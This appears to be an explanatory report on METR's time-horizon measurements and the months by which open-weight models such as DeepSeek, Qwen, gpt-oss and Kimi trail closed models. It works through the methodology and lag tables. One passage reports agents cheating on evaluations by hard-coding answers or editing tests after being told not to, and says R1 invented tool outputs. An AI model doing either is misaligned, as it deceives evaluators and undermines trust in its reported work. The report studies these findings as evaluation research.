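# How many months open-weight AI models trail closed models on long agentic tasks

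## What a time horizon is and how a lag in months is calculated

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Examples include the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and gpt-oss from the American company OpenAI. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, is available only through its developer's own service or interface. Open-weight models usually reach a given level of ability some months after closed models do. The length of this delay matters for policy because once people have copied a model's weights, its developer cannot recall them or monitor their use. On long, multi-step tasks, estimates of the delay range from about two months to about ten. Part of that spread comes from the arithmetic that converts test scores into months.

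A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it works on a task over many steps, using tools and reading the results. For example, it might run a command, see an error, edit a file and try again. The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and runs this loop. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, settings and the scaffold to get a model's best performance. With too little elicitation, the score will be lower than the model can achieve. The host is the company or server that runs an open-weight model for the tester. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens, or word fragments, that an agent may read and write in one attempt. The closed frontier is the best score that any publicly available closed model had reached by a given date.

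### From human working time to a time horizon

Benchmark percentages are a poor way to measure how many months one model trails another. The same model may score 70% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, and once every new model scores near 100%, the test no longer separates them. Researchers at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a person. Their paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), later revised as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

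To measure how long tasks take people, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, for its original study. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, did the longer tasks. They worked in the same environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. This calculation excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks METR had no usable human time, so its researchers estimated one.

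Next, METR's staff try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. For an open-weight model, they also have to find a host that runs it correctly and, because most of the tasks are private, keeps no data. The agent then attempts each task in the main set, eight times in the original study and six under the current procedure, which METR describes on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts each run as a success or a failure, and if a task has a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

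The third step is a curve. For each agent METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are fitted to each agent's record of successes and failures. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When a task is exactly as long as *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two the same size as the step from four to eight, so horizons are always compared as ratios.

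The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. With natural logarithms, σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon equals h × e^(−1.39/β). In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent with that slope and a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of attempts at 24-minute tasks, 64% at one hour, 36% at four hours and 23% at eight. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, and two agents whose horizons differ by a factor of two have success rates about 15 percentage points apart on tasks near those lengths.

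The tasks come from three collections:

- HCAST supplies software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks. The original study used 97 of them, from one minute to about 30 hours long. One asks for a simple fact from Wikipedia (a minute). In another the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and in a third it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write the script (56 minutes).
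- RE-Bench supplies open-ended research engineering problems in machine learning, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The original study used seven.
- SWAA, short for Software Atomic Actions, supplies 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote them so that it could place early models like GPT-2, which failed at everything longer.

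In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it contains 157 HCAST tasks, five RE-Bench environments and the 66 short actions. A program can score all of them.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had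 mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand workers.

The human in the definition is a capable newcomer, because METR's contractors know the field but have never seen the project. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that held generally, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

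The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict. In November 2026 METR added tasks that call for judgment. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the two companies with METR-style horizons extrapolated from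 another index, and finds the extrapolated 80% horizons 33 and 41 times longer.

These are serious objections to using a horizon to draw conclusions about jobs, but they matter less when comparing two models. If messy work shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. This would need to be tested for open-weight and closed models, since there is no reason to assume the factor is the same for both.

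### Two rules for turning scores into months

The simplest way to measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models is to count the months back from its release to the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. This report calls this the look-back rule and uses "lag" to mean its result unless otherwise noted.

The other way starts from the score gap on a single date. Take the best closed horizon and the open-weight model's horizon, work out how many doublings separate them, and multiply by the doubling time, which is how long the closed frontier takes to double its horizon:

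months behind = doubling time × log2( closed horizon ÷ open horizon )

The log2 of a number is how many times you double 1 to reach it, so a ratio of 2 is one doubling and a ratio of 4 is two doublings.

Suppose the following models exist. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Closed A | 1 January | 1 hour |
| Closed B | 1 May | 2 hours |
| Closed C | 1 September | 4 hours |
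| Open X | 1 October | 2 hours |

In this example, the closed frontier's time horizon doubles exactly every four months. Closed B was the first closed model to reach Open X's horizon of two hours, on 1 May, so Open X's lag is five months under the look-back rule. Under the ratio rule, the lag is four months, because the closed frontier's horizon of four hours is one doubling above Open X's two.

If Open X's time horizon were six minutes longer, at two hours and six minutes, it would just pass Closed B. The first closed model to do at least as well would then be Closed C, released one month before Open X. The look-back lag would drop from five months to one, while the lag under the ratio rule would fall only from 4.0 months to 3.7. Six minutes is far smaller than the error in any real horizon estimate, so a look-back lag that depends on a near-tie is unreliable.

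The two rules also give different results when a release is delayed. If Open X keeps its two-hour horizon but comes out on 1 December, with no new closed model in the meantime, its lag becomes seven months. The ratio rule still gives four months, because it compares Open X with Closed C and doesn't count the three months that Closed C has been on the market.

The rules would agree exactly if closed models came out every day and their horizon grew smoothly as H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/D), where *D* is the doubling time. An open-weight model released on day *T* with a lag of *L* would then match the closed frontier of day T − L. Dividing H(T) by H(T − L) gives 2^(L/D), and solving for *L* gives the ratio rule. Real closed models come out some months apart, so the frontier rises in jumps, and these cause nearly all the disagreement in the example. On 1 October the smooth trend through the three closed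 models was at about 4.8 hours, but the best available model still had a four-hour horizon. Measured against the trend, Open X, with its two-hour horizon, is five months behind, the same as its look-back lag.

The look-back rule needs no assumption about the speed of progress, and it works on any score that ranks models, including a plain percentage. But because it uses only the ranking, a trivial difference in scores can make the lag jump. The ratio rule is steadier, but it depends on a doubling time that somebody has to choose.

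### METR's doubling times

METR calculates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. In the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, for models from 2019 onwards. Their revised version, which includes newer models, gives 207 days. They already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but had data on few models from that year.

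The January 2026 revision strengthened the suspicion. Using the larger task set, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. The table below compares these estimates with the original task set's figures for the same periods and shows what each would imply under the ratio rule. Brackets hold 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

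| Task set and models | Doubling time, days | In months | Months behind at a fourfold ratio | Horizon ratio that a six-month lag produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, since 2019 | 212 (171–249) | 7.0 | 13.9 | 1.8 |
| Original, since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 5.4 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 (107–161) | 4.3 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Original, since 2024 | 109 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

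When time horizons double faster, the same ratio between two models' horizons means a shorter lag, because the ratio determines only how many doublings separate them. A closed model with four times the horizon of an open-weight model is two doublings ahead. The open-weight model's lag is then 14 months if the closed frontier's horizon doubled every seven months, but less than six months if it doubled in under three.

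The last column reverses the calculation, going from a lag in months to a ratio between horizons. If the closed frontier speeds up while open-weight models stay exactly six months behind, the ratio grows from 1.8 to 4.2. A common mistake is to see this widening gap on a chart and conclude that open-weight models are losing ground, even though the lag in months hasn't changed.

The choice of doubling time can therefore matter as much as the measurement. The doubling time should come from the period in which the closed frontier crossed the gap. Applying the seven-month average since 2019 to a gap that opened in 2026 would make open-weight models look much further behind than they are, and applying the fastest doubling time to a gap from 2023 would make them look closer than they were.

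Some of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in the tasks. Between the original set and Time Horizon 1.1, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions make the trend line steeper even though the models are the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but it still prefers the new set. METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 under both versions, using the old estimates for models it did not retest.

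METR revised the measurements again on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

### How firm the numbers are

A horizon is estimated from a limited number of tasks, and a different but equally reasonable set would have given a different estimate. METR uses bootstrapping to estimate how much the result would vary. It resamples the task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then resamples the tasks within those families and the runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

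The intervals around horizon estimates are wide. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimate, or 1.2 doublings, which is about five months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. From its lower end to its upper end, that interval covers nearly 16 months of progress at the same rate. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks, the guesswork in estimating how long they take humans, and a test that had become almost too easy for the best models. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

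A lag of a few months is easier to measure than those intervals suggest, because the errors in different models' horizons move together. If a draw happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon goes up, and the ratio between two models changes much less than either horizon does. The independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in another way in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by reworking the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if one model in a pair received the smallest of those corrections and the other the largest, the lag given by the ratio rule would change by less than a month at a 4.3-month doubling time.

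Cancellation assumes that a given ratio between horizons means the same thing everywhere on the scale, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it does not. They refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time they take humans rises from about two to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Two models with horizons in the two-to-30-minute range can appear several doublings apart but be close in ability. The problem mainly affects weaker and older models, because above 30 minutes the relation between human time and difficulty is close to the straight line that METR assumes.

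The longest time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few tasks at that length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged set nearly saturated, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on it are unreliable. When two models solve almost every task, both horizons depend on the few tasks that remain, and neither rule has much data to use.

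The last weakness is incomplete coverage. METR tests the models it has time and reason to test, and tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable ones. Its page named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. Omitting a closed model biases the comparison toward a smaller gap. If the missing model was the first to reach some score, the look-back rule selects a later one and the lag is too short. If it was the best closed model on the comparison date, the ratio rule also understates the gap.

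## METR's 2025 test of six DeepSeek and Qwen models

On 27 June 2025, METR published time horizons for six Chinese open-weight models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from DeepSeek. These results are now dated. The newest of the six, released in May 2025, had a horizon of about half an hour, while in March 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The results are still a good worked example because METR released a single data file with horizons, confidence intervals and release dates for both open-weight and closed models. Anyone can use it to calculate a lag and see how easily the result changes.

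Each model attempted 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench eight times, for 6,288 runs in all. METR added the very short SWAA tasks and fitted its usual S-shaped curve to the results. It ran all six models in its Triframe scaffold, with slight changes for each, and spent about one working day per model on elicitation. Each run was capped at two or eight million tokens. METR accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to outside hosts. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not take part, whereas METR's *Evaluation reports* list the tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as partnerships.

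METR used a monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini to rate the runs for cheating on a scale from 0 to 10, and its staff read every run rated 8 or higher. They found 38 cheating attempts: 15 by DeepSeek-R1-0528, ten by DeepSeek-V3, six by DeepSeek-V3-0324, three by Qwen2-72B, and two each by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. Most often, the agent hard-coded an answer to fit the test cases or edited the tests after being told not to. METR scored cheating runs as zero. None of the 38 attempts had earned full marks, and even R1-0528 cheated in only 1.4% of its runs, so scoring them as zero can hardly have changed any model's time horizon.

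The table lists the six models alongside every closed model in the file, from GPT-4 onwards, that set a new high among closed models. The last four digits in two of the DeepSeek names are the month and day of an updated version. Anthropic named two models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the table marks them "original" and "new".

| Released | Model | Type | 50% horizon, minutes (95% interval) | 80% horizon, minutes |
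|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Closed | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 1.0 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 1106 | Closed | 8.6 (4.3–16.3) | 1.5 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Closed | 9.2 (4.4–18.1) | 1.7 |
| 7 June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | Open-weight | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | 0.4 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | Closed | 18.2 (9.3–35.0) | 3.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Closed | 22.1 (11.4–40.1) | 4.6 |
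| 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Open-weight | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | 0.9 |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Closed | 29.0 (13.0–58.4) | 4.6 |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Closed | 39.2 (17.8–82.2) | 6.0 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | 3.9 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | 4.3 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 54.2 (27.9–89.0) | 15.2 |
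| 24 March 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Open-weight | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | 5.3 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Closed | 92.2 (46.2–169.4) | 20.4 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open-weight | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | 3.8 |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous capabilities as frontier models from late 2024. R1-0528's 31-minute horizon supports this, as it falls between those of the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 and o1 of December 2024.

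These figures come from METR's original task set and should be compared only with other figures from that set. When METR moved to an enlarged set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because it skipped models that had been far from the frontier at release. Its table of revised horizons includes no DeepSeek or Qwen models. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes in that revision, so comparing its new figure with Qwen2.5-72B's old 5.2 minutes would wrongly put the Qwen model ahead.

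### The lags in months

METR stated its conclusion in words. The lags below are this report's own calculations, which apply the look-back rule to METR's horizons and release dates. For each open-weight model, the table lists the first closed model with a horizon at least as long.

| Open-weight model | First closed match, 50% horizon | Lag | First closed match, 80% horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
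| Qwen2-72B | GPT-4 | 451 days (14.8 months) | GPT-4 | 451 days (14.8 months) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 | 555 days (18.2 months) | GPT-4 | 555 days (18.2 months) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | o1-preview | 105 days (3.4 months) | o1-preview | 105 days (3.4 months) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 90 days (3.0 months) | o1-preview | 130 days (4.3 months) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 153 days (5.0 months) | o1 | 109 days (3.6 months) |
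| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | o1 | 174 days (5.7 months) | o1-preview | 258 days (8.5 months) |

The Qwen models of 2024 trail by well over a year and the DeepSeek models by three to six months at the 50% level. This large difference holds in every check in this section. It is weaker evidence that open-weight models as a whole caught up in late 2024, because the file has no other open-weight models from earlier that year, such as Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. METR did make a similar point about DeepSeek alone. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) notes in a footnote that DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, did worse on most benchmarks than GPT-4, which had come out 14 months earlier.

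In the table, Qwen2-72B has less than half the horizon of Qwen2.5-72B, yet its lag is more than three months shorter. The file contains no closed model between GPT-3.5, at 0.6 minutes, and GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, so any open-weight model in that range is matched to GPT-4. Both Qwen models are in that range, and Qwen2-72B has the shorter lag because it came out earlier. Its actual lag is therefore at least 15 months.

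DeepSeek's look-back lag grew from three months in January 2025 to nearly six in May. Over that period, its best 50% horizon rose by 16%, from 26.9 minutes to 31.2, while the longest closed-model horizon rose from 39 minutes to 92. With only two data points, both uncertain, this is weak evidence that the lag is widening.

### Near-ties

DeepSeek-V3's horizon is 18.47 minutes, slightly longer than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18.22. Under the rule, the Claude model therefore doesn't count as a match, and V3 is matched with o1-preview, which came out 105 days before it. If V3's horizon had been 16 seconds shorter, its match would have been the Claude model and its lag 189 days. The confidence interval for V3's horizon runs from 9 to 35 minutes, so the measurement isn't precise enough to detect a 16-second difference.

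Even within METR's file, the order of the Claude model and V3 depends on the measure. The file also gives each model's average score across the tasks, which does not depend on a fitted curve. By average score, the Claude model leads V3, 47.7% to 47.4%, and V3's lag becomes 189 days. Each of the other five open-weight models matches the same closed model by average score as by 50% horizon.

In five of the six comparisons, a closed model's time horizon is within 8% of the open-weight model's, and the gap is smallest for V3. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) advised against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. By that standard, none of these five orderings is firm. The table gives each lag as measured, then the lag if the order of the two models were reversed.

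| Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Difference in horizon | Lag, months | Lag if the order were reversed | Interpolated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 | 3.7% shorter | 18.2 | 10.4 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 1.4% longer | 3.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 7.1% shorter | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | o1-preview | 4.6% longer | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
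| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 7.5% longer | 5.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The last column is a simple repair. An open-weight model's horizon *h* falls between that of the last closed record it beat, *h*₁ (released on date *T*₁), and that of the next closed record, *h*₂ (released on *T*₂). If the closed frontier had risen smoothly between those dates, it would have reached *h* on

T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) × log(h ÷ h₁) ÷ log(h₂ ÷ h₁)

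On a logarithmic scale, V3's time horizon is 7% of the way from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to o1-preview's. Those two models came out 84 days apart, so the smoothed frontier reached V3's level six days after the Claude release, on 26 June 2024. V3 came out on 26 December, which makes the lag exactly six months. With smoothing, a change of a few seconds in V3's horizon moves the lag by a few days.

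Interpolation helps only where closed records are close together. The closed models nearest to Qwen2.5-72B are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are dated a year apart and differ ninefold in horizon. If Qwen2.5-72B's horizon had been 12 seconds longer, it would have passed GPT-4. Its look-back lag would then have dropped at once to ten months, while its interpolated lag would have started to fall gradually from 18 months. For the DeepSeek models, the interpolated figures summarize the lag better than the raw ones: about six months for V3 and V3-0324, a little over three for R1, and nearly seven for R1-0528.

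### The 50% or the 80% horizon

Using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon raises the lag for two of the four DeepSeek models, lowers it for V3-0324, and leaves it unchanged for V3. R1-0528's lag changes the most, from 174 days to 258. That model has the longest 50% horizon of the four but the shortest 80% horizon.

This pattern arises because R1-0528's fitted curve is flatter. Its 50% horizon is 8.3 times its 80% horizon, compared with 4.4 times for V3-0324. These ratios correspond to slopes (β) of about 0.65 and 0.94. The curves cross at tasks of about 12 minutes, where both models have a predicted success rate of about 65%. V3-0324 has the higher predicted rate on shorter tasks, and R1-0528 has the higher rate on longer ones.

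R1-0528 may really be less dependable on easy tasks and more persistent on hard ones, or the curve-fitting could have produced this result. METR (2026) examined its own modelling assumptions and found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on tasks that ought to be trivial. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR demonstrated this on Claude Opus 4.6 by replacing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

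In the same analysis, METR tried giving every model the same slope, which predicted held-out results better than the standard method of fitting a separate slope for each model. With a common slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the ranking is identical at both levels and the difference between 174 and 258 days disappears. METR also found that, until March 2026, a mistake in its fitting procedure had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which generally lowered 80% horizons and tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models.

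The 80% estimate is also much less precise. R1-0528's interval runs from 1.1 to 11.5 minutes. With the closed models held at their central estimates, the lower end gives a lag of almost 19 months and the upper end about three. The 50% horizon therefore deserves more weight when comparing models, but the 80% figures are still relevant to a user who needs an agent to succeed four times in five. On the day R1-0528 was released, o3's 80% horizon was 5.4 times as long as R1-0528's, compared with three times as long at the 50% level.

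### The score gap to o3

The ratio rule compares R1-0528 with o3, the best closed model available when R1-0528 came out on 28 May 2025. o3's horizon of 92.2 minutes was 2.96 times R1-0528's 31.2 minutes, a gap of 1.56 doublings. That puts R1-0528 about 11 months behind using METR's original doubling time of seven months, or 6.7 months behind using its later figure of 4.3 months for models since 2023.

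R1-0528's score gap converts to 5.6 months if time horizons double every 109 days, the rate the original task set gives for models since 2024. The step from o1 to o3 fits that rate closely, since the horizon grew 2.35-fold in 132 days, or one doubling every 107 days. METR's headline rate at the time, one doubling every seven months, is too slow for this period because the best closed models' time horizon rose from 31 minutes to 92 between late 2024 and April 2025.

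Dating the moment when the closed frontier passed R1-0528's level requires adding another 1.4 months, because o3 had already been out for six weeks when R1-0528 was released. The total is then seven months, close to the interpolated 6.8. The two methods agree once the doubling time matches the period, so most of the spread between six and 11 months came from the choice of trend line.

### How far the wide intervals matter

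All these lags use METR's central estimates, but R1-0528's lag changes greatly across its 95% interval, which runs from 13 to 64 minutes. At 13 minutes, the first closed model to match it is the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 342 days (11 months) earlier. At 64 minutes, it beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the first closed models to match it are o3 and o4-mini, released 42 days (1.4 months) earlier.

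That range is too wide because it varies one model's horizon and holds the others fixed. The models share one set of tasks, so their horizons tend to be too high or too low together. If all of them rise by the same factor, no look-back lag changes.

The models tend to solve the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between the success rates of any two models across tasks, much of it because long tasks are hard for all models. After they allowed for task length, the correlation was 0.40, so a task that is harder than its length suggests for one model is often, though far from always, harder for another. In its January note, METR was cautious about how much this helps, describing the error in a comparison between models as only "a bit smaller" than the error in a single horizon.

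METR had already tested two of the six models on different selections of tasks. In February 2025, it estimated DeepSeek-V3's time horizon at about 30 minutes on 83 tasks and judged the model to be on par with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In March, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reported a horizon of 35 minutes for R1 on 76 tasks and found that it performed slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

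By June, METR's estimate of V3's horizon had fallen from 30 minutes to 18.5 and R1's from 35 to 26.9, although neither model had changed. The task set now included the SWAA tasks, which take a person a few seconds each, while the shortest tasks in the earlier tests took five minutes. But V3 was still level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 was still between o1-preview and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is good evidence that comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves.

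The ratio between two models' horizons can change even when the same organisation tests both. In March, R1's horizon was only about 6% longer than V3's, but in June it was 46% longer. The ratio had grown by a factor of nearly 1.4 in less than four months. METR had warned in March that this particular gap depended on the choice of tasks.

If R1-0528's horizon is off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction relative to the closed models, it lies between 21 minutes, which gives a look-back lag of 8.5 months, and 47 minutes, which gives a lag of 3.1 months. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, set slightly above the only shift that appears in METR's published results. The resulting range of lags is about half as wide as the range of 1.4 to 11 months, and it is compatible with METR's verdict of late 2024.

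### Different lags for different kinds of task

The two earlier reports are also the only ones in which METR directly stated how many months these models lag. In the V3 report, METR put open-weight models six months behind, which agrees with both the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release date and the interpolated figure. In the R1 report, METR put them seven months behind, which is harder to derive from the horizons. METR placed R1 at roughly the level of the frontier in September 2024, just over four months before R1's release and less than six before the report. The longer figure may also reflect a separate test, in which R1 did considerably worse.

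The RE-Bench test used six of the benchmark's machine-learning research problems and gave agents a fixed amount of time. V3 performed about as well as Claude 3 Opus, released almost ten months earlier, and R1 about as well as GPT-4o, released eight months earlier. These lags are roughly two to three times as long as the same models' look-back lags on the general set. They are imprecise because METR put less work into elicitation on RE-Bench and used only six problems.

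DeepSeek-V3's lag was smaller on short questions. In the V3 report, the model did about as well as the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was just two months older, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. METR repeated the test with reworded questions and with 18 unpublished ones, and found no sign that V3 had memorised the answers. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore about two months behind on short questions, three to six months behind on METR's general agent tasks, and perhaps ten months behind on open-ended research problems.

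METR observed faults in the runs that may explain these results. V3 often repeated actions that had already failed and behaved more like a chatbot than an agent. R1 sometimes invented the output of tools it had never run and was poor at debugging its own code. Such a fault does little harm in a single answer, but in a run of many steps it can ruin the steps that follow. METR thought even basic further training for agent work might significantly improve both models' results.

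## METR's results for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, and the thin record since

METR tested two more open-weight models in the second half of 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November. METR put their 50% time horizons at 45 and 58 minutes, respectively. K2 Thinking's time horizon implies a lag of about eight months, longer than for any of the DeepSeek models. METR's log of its measurements, which runs to 8 May 2026, has no open-weight model after K2 Thinking.

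The table compares gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the closed models that set new highs around the same time. All the horizons come from METR's original task set and are its later figures, which are a few percent higher than those it first published, probably because it corrected its curve-fitting in March 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, for instance, rose from 54 minutes to 56.

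| Released | Model | Type | 50% horizon, minutes | 80% horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Closed | 41 | 6 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 56 | 15 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Closed | 94 | 21 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open-weight | 32 | 4 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | Closed | 109 | 15 |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 45 | 7 |
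| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | 138 | 27 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | 58 | 12 |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Closed | 173 | 32 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 289 | 27 |

### gpt-oss-120b

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 162 days before gpt-oss-120b, was the first closed model with a time horizon at least as long, so the look-back lag is 5.3 months. But gpt-oss-120b's horizon was only four minutes longer than o1's, and counting o1 as a match would make the lag eight months. Interpolating between the two closed models gives 7.2 months, which is the better figure to use.

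Two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5, which had a time horizon three times as long. OpenAI could have published stronger weights than it did, so at least some of the lag of open-weight models reflects what companies choose to release. Chinese developers' more limited computing power is a common explanation for the lag, but it can't explain a gap between two models from the same American company.

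### Kimi K2 Thinking

K2 Thinking is a fair choice for judging open-weight models because CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it in November 2025 and found it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

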